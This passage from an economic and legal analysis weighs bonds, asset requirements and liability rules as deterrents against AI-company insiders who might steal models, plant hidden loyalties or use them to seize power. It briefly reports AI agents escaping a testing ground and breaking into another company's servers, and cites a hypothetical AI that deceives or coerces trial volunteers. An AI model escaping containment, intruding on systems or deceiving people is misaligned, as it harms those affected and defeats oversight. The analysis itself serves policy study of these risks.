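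How large the bond must be depends on the value of the bribe, *b*, and the chance of getting caught, *p*, the two quantities in Becker and Stigler's model. If officials who get caught lose both the bribe and a bond of *B*, the bond deters them when

*p*·*B* > (1 − *p*)·*b*.

If an insider is offered a $10,000 bribe and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the bond must exceed $90,000 to deter them. If the chance is 50%, a bond above $10,000 is enough. An employer can therefore choose between a large bond and close supervision.

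### What a bond would add

The researcher in the earlier examples has $50 million, a 30% chance of escaping the courts and an 80% chance of having to pay if the attempt fails. Their expected loss is $28 million, which deters them from pursuing prizes below about $93 million. Suppose that $20 million of the $50 million is now with an independent holder, who keeps it after any attempt, including a successful one. Only the other $30 million depends on the courts, so the expected loss becomes

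$20 million + 0.7 × 0.8 × $30 million = $36.8 million.

Dividing by the 30% chance of success gives a deterred prize of about $123 million.

Of the extra $8.8 million, $6 million comes from successful attempts, after which the researcher would otherwise have paid nothing. The other $2.8 million comes from failed attempts after which creditors would have collected nothing. Most of the benefit depends on whether the holder can keep the money from a researcher who has succeeded. If the holder had to return it to successful researchers, the deterred prize would be about $103 million.

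| Chance of success | Deterred prize without a bond | Deterred prize with a $20 million bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 10% | $360 million | $416 million |
| 30% | $93 million | $123 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $64 million |
| 90% | $4.4 million | $25 million |
| 99% | $0.4 million | $20 million |

The bond makes the largest proportional difference for people who are likely to succeed. But losing $20 million probably won't deter someone with a 99% chance of controlling a government.

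A bank in California would normally release a deposit if a court ordered it to, and a plotter who had captured the courts could obtain that order. A holder in another country would be safer, unless that country's government was afraid of the new ruler. The holder also has to find out about misconduct before it can withhold the bond. An engineer who secretly trained a model to favour somebody, and was never suspected, would collect the bond with interest after leaving. The holder could keep the money for several years after people leave to allow more time for detection, but innocent employees would have to wait just as long.

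Bonds are more useful against people who hide their assets. If the researcher moved $25 million into trusts before acting, the threat of a lawsuit alone would deter them only if the prize were below $47 million. If $20 million were already in a bond, creditors could reach only $5 million more, but the threshold would still be $76 million.

A bond would also make accomplices more expensive. In the earlier example, a leader had to pay an engineer with $5 million at least $2.8 million in advance to join a plot with a 30% chance of success. If $2 million of the engineer's money were in a bond, the minimum payment would rise to about $3.7 million. For twenty engineers, the total would rise from $56 million to about $74 million, which a founder with billions could still afford.

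None of this gets around the limit on what the insider owns, even if the researcher puts all $50 million into a bond.

### Why employers rarely ask for bonds

Employers spend money on catching dishonest staff, which is odd if bonds work as well as theory suggests. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) begins with a model in which employers should spend nothing on monitoring. Even then, a firm catches a few offenders by luck. Its cheapest policy is to pay the ordinary wage and demand a bond at least equal to the value of the offence divided by the small chance of being caught. If stealing is worth $1,000 to a worker and the firm catches one thief in a hundred, a bond of $100,000 is enough. Honest workers get their money back, so a larger bond costs the firm nothing.

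Real firms monitor their workers extensively. In 1983, about 7% of workers in private American firms outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Bank of America used 20 people and about $1 million a year to watch 3,500 employees in its credit card division. Companies check every expense claim, when they could inspect a few and punish cheats severely. Even so, estimates of employee theft ranged from $15 billion to $56 billion a year.

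Workers' lack of cash doesn't fully explain why firms don't ask for bonds. A worker with $5,000 in savings cannot post $100,000, but as Dickens and colleagues pointed out, firms don't ask for the $5,000 either. Cash is also less of a problem for some people at AI companies. The salaried engineer, with $1 million that creditors can reach, might manage a bond of $200,000. Many of Anthropic's employees could post millions of dollars in shares, but an employer's shares are poor security because the act that forfeits them may also destroy much of their value.

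Workers might also fear losing a bond by mistake. An employer would have to pay risk-averse workers extra to accept that risk, and careful monitoring could make mistakes rarer. Dickens and colleagues doubted that this explained much of why employers monitor workers. Workers had objected so strongly to computer monitoring that members of Congress tried to restrict it, which would be strange if its main purpose were to protect workers.

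The penalty rule, under which courts refuse to enforce excessive agreed sums, is a better explanation. But Dickens and colleagues noted that few employment cases had tested its limits, and one would expect more if many employers were pushing against it. They suspected that ideas of fairness mattered more. Managers hesitate to impose a punishment that looks far worse than the offence, and honest workers may resent a demand for a bond as a sign of distrust. If they work less as a result, the bond can cost more than the theft it prevents. This is a particular concern for an AI company because its researchers can often find work at a competitor that doesn't ask for a bond.

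Bonds also cost honest people money. If the account holding a researcher's $20 million bond pays 4% and the researcher could earn 7% elsewhere, the bond costs them $600,000 a year, and the company would probably have to raise their pay to match. For 100 people, that would be $60 million a year. The expense would at least give the company a reason to let fewer people use its strongest models without supervision.

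A bond also gives workers no extra reason to avoid a major offence if they would lose all of it over a minor one. Dickens and colleagues suggested that workers forfeit a larger share for a more serious offence. An engineer might lose 1% of the bond for sharing a password and all of it for copying a model. Once the whole bond is gone, it has the same weakness as a lawsuit, because the engineer has nothing more to lose.

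A company that notices someone copying an AI model may be able to cut the connection before the copy is complete, whereas a bond can do nothing once the person has decided to go ahead. The theory leaves out this advantage of monitoring because it assumes that catching an offender matters only if it leads to a penalty.

### What California allows

According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 402*, a California employer may not take a cash bond from an employee unless it entrusts the employee with property "of an equivalent value" or regularly advances goods for the employee to deliver or sell. This exception seems to have been written for people who carry an employer's cash or stock, though an AI company might argue that employees who can copy a model worth billions are looking after property worth far more than $20 million. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 404* requires employers to return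 the bond, with interest, as soon as the employee returns the property and fulfils the agreement. That requirement is a poor fit for a model, because an engineer who works on it through the company's computers has nothing to return, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place.

Even a lawful bond would be a weak threat. Under section 403 of the *California Code, Labor Code* (FindLaw), the cash must go into a savings account at a bank authorised to do business in the state, and neither employer nor employee can withdraw it without the other's signature. This protects workers from a greedy employer, but it also lets a guilty employee hold up payment by refusing to sign.

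Public.Law's *Labor Code section 405* allows property that an employee puts up as a bond to be used only to settle accounts between employee and employer, or to be returned to the employee. No contract can change this, and an employer who uses the property for anything else is guilty of theft. The company could therefore recover a debt from the bond, but it probably couldn't keep $20 million over a breach that cost it $1 million. According to Seyfarth, any property an employee puts up as part of an employment contract counts as a bond, whatever the contract calls it. An employer that requires a bond must also pay its cost, under section 401 in Justia's *Labor Code Section 400-410* (2010).

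Section 404 protects the bond from every money judgment except one between the employer and the employee, or people who have taken over their rights. If the researcher posted $20 million under these rules and then did $100 billion of harm, members of the public could pursue only the researcher's other $30 million. The bond might make the act less likely, but it would leave less for the victims if the act happened anyway.

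A founder might avoid these sections by posting a bond under an agreement with investors, separate from any employment contract. Lawmakers could also write an exception for people with access to dangerous models. They would then have to decide who controls the money.

### Who should hold the bond?

An employer that can keep a worker's bond has a reason to accuse the worker of misconduct. Giving forfeited bonds to a third party doesn't fully solve this. Dickens and colleagues imagine an employer that must pass them to the Red Cross. This employer gains nothing from a forfeiture, but it can still threaten one to make the worker accept lower pay or worse conditions. Dickens and colleagues suspect that readers would not trust them with $10,000 that they could only give to charity if they were in a position to ask those readers for a favour.

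They doubted that fear of such abuse was why most employers didn't use bonds. If it were, large firms with reputations to protect could ask for bigger bonds and pay lower wages, but they pay more. An AI company, however, might want silence about a danger to the public, which could be worth much more to it than a pay cut.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 illustrates the problem, although it concerned jobs rather than bonds. That July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Two OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the investigation, Korbak as METR's technical point of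 contact. OpenAI then dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations but did not disclose the specific reasons. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

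Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had permission to use it for recruiting, had asked for the access to be removed, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and believed the three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI has repeatedly denied such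 allegations and says it has not abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. But the letter's warning about fear among the remaining staff matters for bonds even if OpenAI had good reasons for the firings. Employees who are unsure what is allowed may avoid even permitted actions. Suppose an employee thinks that calling an outside evaluator carries a 5% risk of dismissal. If dismissal also meant losing a $20 million bond, the call would cost them another $1 million on average. An executive planning a coup could use that threat to deter the people most likely to expose the plot.

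A safer arrangement would have a bank or trustee hold the money and independent arbitrators decide whether the employee forfeits it. The employer could file a complaint, but it would have to show its evidence to the employee, who could answer it and appeal. The grounds would need to be narrow and known in advance, such as copying a model out of the company's systems or disabling its access records. "Breach of trust" would be too vague. The agreement should also say that no one can lose their bond for reporting a danger to a regulator or an approved evaluator.

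Somebody outside the company, perhaps an auditor, should also be able to file complaints, because a chief executive's staff are unlikely to file one against their boss. Forfeited money could go to victims. Becker and Stigler also considered letting enforcers share the compensation victims claim, which would reward enforcers for catching people. But arbitrators who received a share of the bond would have a reason to find people guilty, so they should earn the same fee whatever they decide. They might still take bribes, since a guilty researcher could offer them $5 million to save $20 million.

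### Admitting only people who can pay

A company or government could also let people keep their money but give access only to those who have enough assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied such requirements for risky activities in general. In his model, the state can see what people own but not how careful they are or how much they gain from the activity.

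The person from the accident example, who skips the precaution, causes $10,000 of harm on average but expects to pay only $3,000. If they gain between $3,000 and $10,000 from the activity, they will take part when they shouldn't, so an asset requirement that excludes them is useful. If they gain $15,000, they ought to take part even though they are careless, so the requirement wrongly excludes them.

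Shavell proved that a minimum asset requirement is worthwhile only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the average harm people would do if they took no care at all. In the example, the average gain would have to be below $10,000. He also proved that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. Someone with $99,000 who could do $100,000 of harm already has nearly the right incentives, so admitting them does almost no damage, while excluding them could prevent a valuable activity.

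In Shavell's model, asset requirements work by keeping out the people with the least to lose, not by making those who qualify more careful. If an AI company gave access to its strongest models only to people with $50 million, it would exclude salaried engineers and most young researchers, including some whose work makes the models safer. It would admit every founder, even though Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider threat. Shavell assumed, for simplicity, that what people own is unrelated to what they gain. That is a poor assumption about a coup, because the richest people at an AI company often also have the most power and the best chance of using it to take more.

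The requirement is also easier to evade than a bond. A researcher could show that they own $50 million, receive access, and then move the money into a trust.

### Texas oil and gas wells

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, which small companies could otherwise avoid paying for through bankruptcy. Insurers based each premium on the driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association. These policies are often called bonds, but the driller usually pays a fee for someone else's promise to pay rather than handing over the whole sum.

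In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the effects of the bond requirement using state records and differences in how it affected firms. Small firms produced less, and their environmental record improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some expensive production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that this production may have cost society more than it was worth. These results match the predictions of the theory of judgment-proof firms.

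The requirement did not make every company pay for its own cleanup. In 2020, 31 companies together worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas and left many abandoned wells, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. The state based the size of a bond on how many wells a company had. A campaigner quoted in the article expected taxpayers to pay for plugging many of the abandoned wells.

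The Texas results are hard to apply to AI insiders because drillers differ from them in two ways. A driller can reduce pollution by spending more on maintenance, but an insider who wants to seize power can avoid the harm only by giving up that aim. Drillers also repeat the same work at many wells, so an insurer can learn from past leaks and charge careless firms more. A researcher who plans one catastrophic act may have a perfect record until that day, which would give an insurer no reason to charge more.

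Moving the work to larger firms helped in Texas because those firms had more to lose and better records. If access moved to richer insiders, the people with access would also have more to lose, but this could leave a few founders in control of the strongest models.

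## Would it help to make executives, the company or its rivals pay?

When an insider can't pay for the harm they do, a court may be able to make others pay, such as the insider's employer or the executives who should have stopped the insider. One proposal would make the company's rivals pay too. Any of these might have more money for victims, and the threat of paying might make them supervise insiders more closely.

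An executive who supervises badly is more like a careless driver than a plotter, so the threat of a penalty far smaller than the harm may still change their behavior. The company also pays for most of the precautions they would take. Suppose a head of security who owns $5 million is considering a $20 million monitoring system that would reduce the chance of a catastrophic theft from 1% to 0.5%. If the theft would cost them everything they own, the system is worth 0.5% of $5 million, or $25,000, to them. They wouldn't buy it with their own money, but they might well buy it with the company's, as long as the expense didn't reduce their bonus by more than $25,000.

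### The TEPCO executives

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the reactors overheated. Shareholders of the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later sued five former executives on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion, then worth $94 billion (Yamaguchi, *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis*, 2022). CNIC's *News Watch*, a bulletin from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, named them as former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, former president Masataka Shimizu, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. The court found the fifth, Akio Komori, not responsible (Fortune, 2022). In the court's view he had also neglected his duty, but only from July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

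According to the appeal judgment published by Courts of Japan, the award consisted of ¥7.1 trillion for compensating victims, ¥4.6 trillion for decontamination and storage, and ¥1.6 trillion for dismantling the plant and treating contaminated water. Interest at 5% would have added about ¥670 billion a year. If each of the four had owned ¥1 billion (about $7 million), together they could have paid 0.03% of the award.

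The case depended on a 2002 government assessment that concluded that a type of earthquake that causes unusually large tsunamis could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used it to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the main buildings of four reactors stood on ground at 10 metres. They told Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, that keeping the water out might take a wall about 10 metres high. He decided to have a professional society of civil engineers review the assessment before TEPCO committed to building anything, and work on the defences stopped.

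The District Court considered the assessment scientifically credible and the tsunami foreseeable. The Tokyo High Court disagreed and cancelled the award in June 2025. It reasoned that TEPCO could not realistically have finished a wall before March 2011, even if Muto had ordered one at once. The court held that only a shutdown would have prevented the accident, so the executives were at fault only if they could have foreseen a danger urgent enough to require one.

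The judges listed several reasons for doubt. The body that produced the assessment had graded its confidence in both the location and the probability of such an earthquake as C on a scale from A to D. In a 2004 survey, six seismologists gave an average weight of 60% to the view that the earthquake could happen anywhere along that stretch, and 40% to the view that it would happen only where one had happened before. The nuclear regulator had accepted TEPCO's plan to treat the question as a matter for further research. Even the engineers who wanted the wall felt no urgency and mainly expected that an expert on the regulator's review panel would insist on it.

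Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident even if it was not at fault. The High Court refused to apply the same rule to directors, who are liable only if they were at fault, however severe the accident. But it added that, after Fukushima, courts should expect more of nuclear directors and accept a less specific warning as enough.

The ruling conflicts with the findings of a parliamentary commission, which called the accident a "manmade disaster" in 2012, as JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* points out. The shareholders, who had wanted an even larger award, said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to TerraDaily. Three months earlier, that court had upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on criminal negligence charges, also on the ground that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, Newsday reported.

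Katsumata died in October 2024, during the appeal. His wife and all but one of his children gave up their inheritance, and the remaining child accepted it with liability for his debts limited to what the estate contained. So even if the award had stood, TEPCO could have collected from his family only what he left.

In practice, the state provided much of the money for TEPCO's compensation payments. Japan's Board of Audit estimated in November 2026 that the government would recover its money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years after that if TEPCO's share price stayed the same, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026).

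TEPCO's executives failed to guard against a tsunami rather than a colleague, but an AI executive could use the same defence. Researchers have published warnings about insiders who might seize power, but experts disagree about how likely this is, and restricting access to the strongest models would slow a company's work. On the High Court's reasoning, a general warning like this might not make an executive liable, but a report that a particular engineer had switched off access logging probably would. A rule like this also gives executives a reason not to ask questions, because they are safer if nobody sends them such a report.

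### Directors' duties in Delaware

Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are registered, tries to deal with executives who avoid finding out about problems. Under *In re Caremark* (1996) and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they deliberately ignore the system they have. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

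Shareholders have had more success suing directors since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had spread listeria and killed three people. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular procedure for discussing it, although food safety was the most important risk for a company that made only ice cream. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead. An AI company's board that never discussed whether its own staff could steal or tamper with its models might be in a similar position.

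A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to officers, the senior managers below the board. They must watch for warning signs in their own area and report them to their superiors or the board. At an AI company, the head of security would therefore have to watch for signs of improper access to the models, and a research chief who learned that someone had secretly altered a training run would have to report it.

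Executives usually pay very little of this liability themselves. A Delaware company can exempt directors from damages for mere carelessness in its charter. It can pay executives' legal costs, and when outsiders sue, it can also pay the damages if the executive acted in good faith. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company generally can't pay the damages, since it would be paying itself, but it can buy insurance that does. In 2021, Boeing's directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, paid by insurers, in a suit about their oversight of the 737 MAX, which had crashed twice.

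*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 cases over about 25 years in which outside directors of public companies (those who were not also managers there) had paid with their own money. If the head of security in the earlier example had only a 5% chance of paying personally after a catastrophe, the monitoring system would be worth $1,250 to them instead of $25,000.

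Companies offer this protection because good candidates might otherwise refuse the job, or become so cautious that the business suffers. Lawmakers could still require executives who knowingly left dangerous models unguarded to pay a fixed part of any award themselves, without insurance. A $2 million award that an executive had to pay personally would deter more than a $200 million award that an insurer would cover.

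### Whom do the new AI laws penalise?

The main AI laws of 2025 and 2026 penalize companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased models from tampering or theft by people inside or outside the company. A developer that breaks its own published rules, lies about its risks or fails to report a serious incident can owe up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

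New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these laws fines chief executives personally for their company's violations.

At Anthropic's November share price, the average employee's stake was worth 44 times California's largest fine for a single violation. Such a fine might embarrass a company but would not affect its finances. These laws may do more by requiring companies to provide information that victims and shareholders could use in their own lawsuits.

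### When does a company pay for a rogue employee?

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This could help victims, since the company may own thousands of times as much as the employee. But courts often decide that a deliberate crime was not part of the job.

A British case is unusually close to what an AI insider might do. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented the company for disciplining him. In late 2013 Morrisons asked him to send its payroll data to its outside auditors. He did, but he kept a copy, and in January 2014 he posted the personal details of nearly 100,000 employees online. He was sentenced to eight years in prison. More than 9,000 of the affected employees sued Morrisons, and two lower courts held it liable, but the UK Supreme Court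 reversed them in 2020. Skelton had received the data through his job, but he was pursuing a personal vendetta when he published it, so the company did not have to pay.

American courts draw a similar line. The California Supreme Court held in *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995) that a hospital was not vicariously liable for a technician who sexually assaulted a patient during an examination. The fact that his job gave him the opportunity was not enough. On this reasoning, an AI company would probably not be liable for an engineer who stole a model to sell it, or trained one to obey a foreign government. The company would be more likely to be liable if the insider had been trying to benefit it, for example by using a model to spy on a competitor.

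Victims could instead argue that the company was itself negligent, perhaps by letting hundreds of people copy its strongest model without supervision. They would have to prove what a careful company would have done, in an industry with few settled standards. Lawmakers could avoid that dispute by following the Japanese nuclear rule and making an AI company pay for harm done with a model taken from it, whoever took it and however careful the company had been.

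A company that has to pay for all the harm its employees cause has good reason to punish them, but often it can do little worse than dismiss them. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, 1993) argues that if dismissal is too weak a threat, the state may need to punish the employees too. Suppose a company would owe $10 billion if an engineer leaked its model. The engineer has $1 million that creditors can reach and would lose another $3 million of future pay on dismissal. The company can threaten the engineer with a loss of at most $4 million, so any further threat would have to be prison.

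With $10 billion at stake, though, the company has a reason to restrict access, require two people to approve any copying, and monitor the records. These measures make the act harder, so they work even on an engineer who no longer cares about penalties.

Yet liability can also discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing. Jennifer Arlen pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company that monitors its staff produces evidence against itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an employee secretly tampers with a model, a 20% chance that anyone outside finds out, and a $1 billion penalty for the company if they do. The company's expected penalty is $2 million. Monitoring would halve the chance of tampering but raise the chance of exposure to 90%, increasing the expected penalty to $4.5 million, so the company would do better not to monitor.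 A rule that cut the penalty by three-quarters for companies that found and reported the tampering themselves would lower the expected penalty with monitoring to about $1.1 million, less than the $2 million without it.

### Could an AI company pay?

Trout tested whether AI companies would be judgment-proof against a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, so Trout thought it extremely unlikely that such a claim would bankrupt them. But smaller companies such as Mistral, whose revenue was running at about $30 million a year, could easily fail.

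Much of what an AI start-up owns is also hard to turn into money for victims. Its value lies in its algorithms, brand and staff, who can join a competitor because California does not enforce noncompete clauses. Trout was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic, then worth about $300 billion and $60 billion, could pay. Neither was likely to have enough cash, but both might be able to raise it if investors didn't panic. xAI seemed better able to pay than one would expect from its revenue, because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and at least one very large computer.

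The two uncertain cases look much stronger at the end of 2026. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in August. At Anthropic's offer price in November, the employees' holdings alone were worth almost four times Trout's figure for the whole company. To raise $20 billion at that price, Anthropic would have to sell about 241 million new shares, roughly as many as one of its co-founders owns.

However, a company's market value isn't cash, and it would probably fall sharply after a catastrophic insider act. If OpenAI lost 80% of its August value, it would still be worth about $170 billion. It could probably pay a claim for $20 billion and might survive one for $100 billion, but it would be judgment-proof against one for $1 trillion.

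Trout concluded that the race for market share does more than inability to pay to make AI companies take too little care, because a company that slows down for safety may lose its place permanently. Safety research also costs a lot at the start and mostly benefits competitors, who can copy the results. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, but each considers only its own share of that damage. A company would have all these problems even if it could pay for the harm it caused.

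Weil treats inability to pay as the central problem. Trout did too in earlier work, and he writes that the new conclusion "came as a surprise". Their disagreement depends largely on the size of the harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses for comparison Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Even OpenAI's full August value would cover only about 5% of the cost of a second pandemic. Trout is probably right about a $20 billion accident at a large company. Weil's concern matters more if an insider helps to overthrow a government, though the race Trout describes would still affect how much supervision a company was willing to accept.

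### Charging for near misses

If no company could pay for a catastrophe, courts might make companies pay for the risk before one happens. Weil proposes this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a company. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill. The company can afford to compensate them, but a system that does this might have done something far worse in another setting. Weil would therefore add punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for.

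In simplified form, the punitive award should be *U*/*q*, where *U* is the expected harm (probability times damage) from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for or insure, and *q* is the chance that the same danger first produces a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit. If a new model has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, *U* is $1 billion. If *q* is 1%, the award would be $100 billion, and the company would pay $1 billion on average, which equals *U*. Larger awards usually do nothing to deter someone who is judgment-proof, but they could work here because the court imposes them after an accident that leaves the company in business.

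The company would still need to have $100 billion. American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would have them drop that requirement in these cases. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also suggested that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $10 million of harm, punitive damages of nine times that would be $90 million, and the company would expect to pay $0.9 million in punitive damages for a risk worth $1 billion. Weil's proposal finds more support in an older decision, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court allowed a punitive award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded.

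Weil's method fits accidents with a faulty AI system quite well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the direct damage may have mattered less than what the break-in suggested about the agents. A careful plotter who secretly trains a model to obey them gives no such warning, because they will try to make sure that nothing looks wrong until the model is in use across a government. As *q* approaches zero, the award under the formula grows without limit, but nobody will ever bring the lawsuit.

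Less ambitious insiders might cause the near misses instead. Suppose an engineer sold fraudsters a few hours of access to an unreleased model, and they used it to steal $10 million. The victims' lawsuit could reveal that the engineer might just as easily have copied the whole model. If the court added damages for that larger risk, every AI company would have a reason to improve its controls before a more dangerous insider got past them. But those controls would do little to stop a research chief who misused authority the company had deliberately granted. Large awards for near misses would also strengthen the reason Arlen identified for companies not to look for misconduct.

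### Making rivals share the bill

Benjamin Gil Friedman, then a law student, proposed that if an AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, other AI companies should have to cover the rest. American states already use a similar arrangement for insurers, in which solvent companies help pay the claims of one that has failed. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

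Suppose a company causes $1 trillion of harm and can pay only $300 billion. If three rivals had to cover the remaining $700 billion in shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, they would owe $280 billion, $245 billion and $175 billion. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the riskiest rival, which has the 40% share, has an expected liability of $280 million a year for another company's conduct. Halving the chance would be worth up to $140 million a year to that rival.

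Friedman hopes that companies would use this money to watch one another. They could agree on safety practices and outside audits, with an exemption from antitrust law. They would also have more reason to share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. At present, a company that builds such a tool pays the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the result. Sharing the liability would therefore help with the race and the lack of safety research, two of the problems that Trout considers more serious than inability to pay.

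A company might take more risks if it knew that others would cover part of the damage, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has nothing left, but he warns that a bankrupt AI company's staff and models might end up with a less scrupulous owner or a hostile state. The rivals could instead start paying once the damages pass a fixed sum, or their money could be a loan that the responsible company must repay. Friedman adds that judgment-proof companies already take risks at the public's expense, whereas his plan would shift that expense to companies that understand the technology and can put pressure on the one taking the risks.

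The rivals might not have the money when victims needed it. If a disaster at one AI company frightened investors away from the industry, every company's ability to pay would fall at the same time. Friedman also acknowledges that his plan depends on the ordinary law of liability. If a court treated a rogue engineer as the UK Supreme Court treated Skelton, neither the engineer's employer nor its rivals would owe anything.

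Unlike Weil's awards, shared liability could affect conduct before anything went wrong. Companies that expected to pay for a stolen model or a hidden loyalty could develop better audits together and require everyone to use them. But no company would want a competitor's staff examining its training data and access records. Those inspectors would be insiders too, with access to two companies' secrets. Independent auditors would be safer. They could check that a company had proper controls, though a clever engineer might still evade those controls.

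Making rival companies share the damages may give them little extra motive to prevent a coup. Their heads already have a great deal to lose if a competitor seizes the government, because a new ruler could confiscate their businesses. If the coup succeeded, no court would be left to collect the rivals' shares of the damages. After a leak or the sabotage of a power grid, however, the courts would still be working, and the rivals would have to pay.

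### When the insider runs the company

All these schemes rely on someone with money supervising the insider, but a chief executive who plans to seize power is in charge of most of the supervisors. Liability for poor oversight adds nothing to the threat against the chief executive, who would already be liable for the act itself. The company's liability is spread across all its shareholders. If the company paid $100 billion and the chief executive owned 2% of the shares, the chief executive would lose about $2 billion, which creditors might have been able to take anyway. The one advantage is that this loss doesn't depend on proving who was responsible.

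The company is also unlikely to sue a person who controls it. Shareholders can sometimes sue on its behalf if they can show that the board is too close to the chief executive to decide fairly whether to sue. They need evidence for this, and since March 2025 Delaware has mostly let them demand only formal records, such as board minutes, which would not mention a plot.

A board that does learn of a plot can dismiss the chief executive, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Nobody had accused Altman of planning a coup, and employees might well behave differently if the board could show them evidence of one. At some companies the founder has enough votes to replace the directors. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

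Making other people liable can still weaken a chief executive's plot if it leads them to interfere. Suppose a founder has $10 billion that creditors can reach, a 30% chance of success and, if the plot fails, an 80% chance of having to pay. The threat of a lawsuit would deter this founder from pursuing prizes below about $19 billion. If the finance chief, head of security and outside directors were alert enough to reduce the chance of success to 20%, that limit would rise to $32 billion, even though the founder would have no more money at stake.

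Whether executives interfere depends on what they would lose by speaking up. Suppose the head of security, who owns $5 million, notices something odd about the founder's use of a model and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a plot. If it is, there is a 70% chance that it fails and leaves the courts working, and in that case a 5% chance that the head of security has to pay everything they own for having ignored the signs. Keeping quiet therefore costs them $17,500 on average. But suppose the company has also promised them $10 million in shares that it has not yet delivered, and there is a 50% chance that they will be dismissed and lose those shares if they report the founder. Speaking up then costs them $5 million on average.

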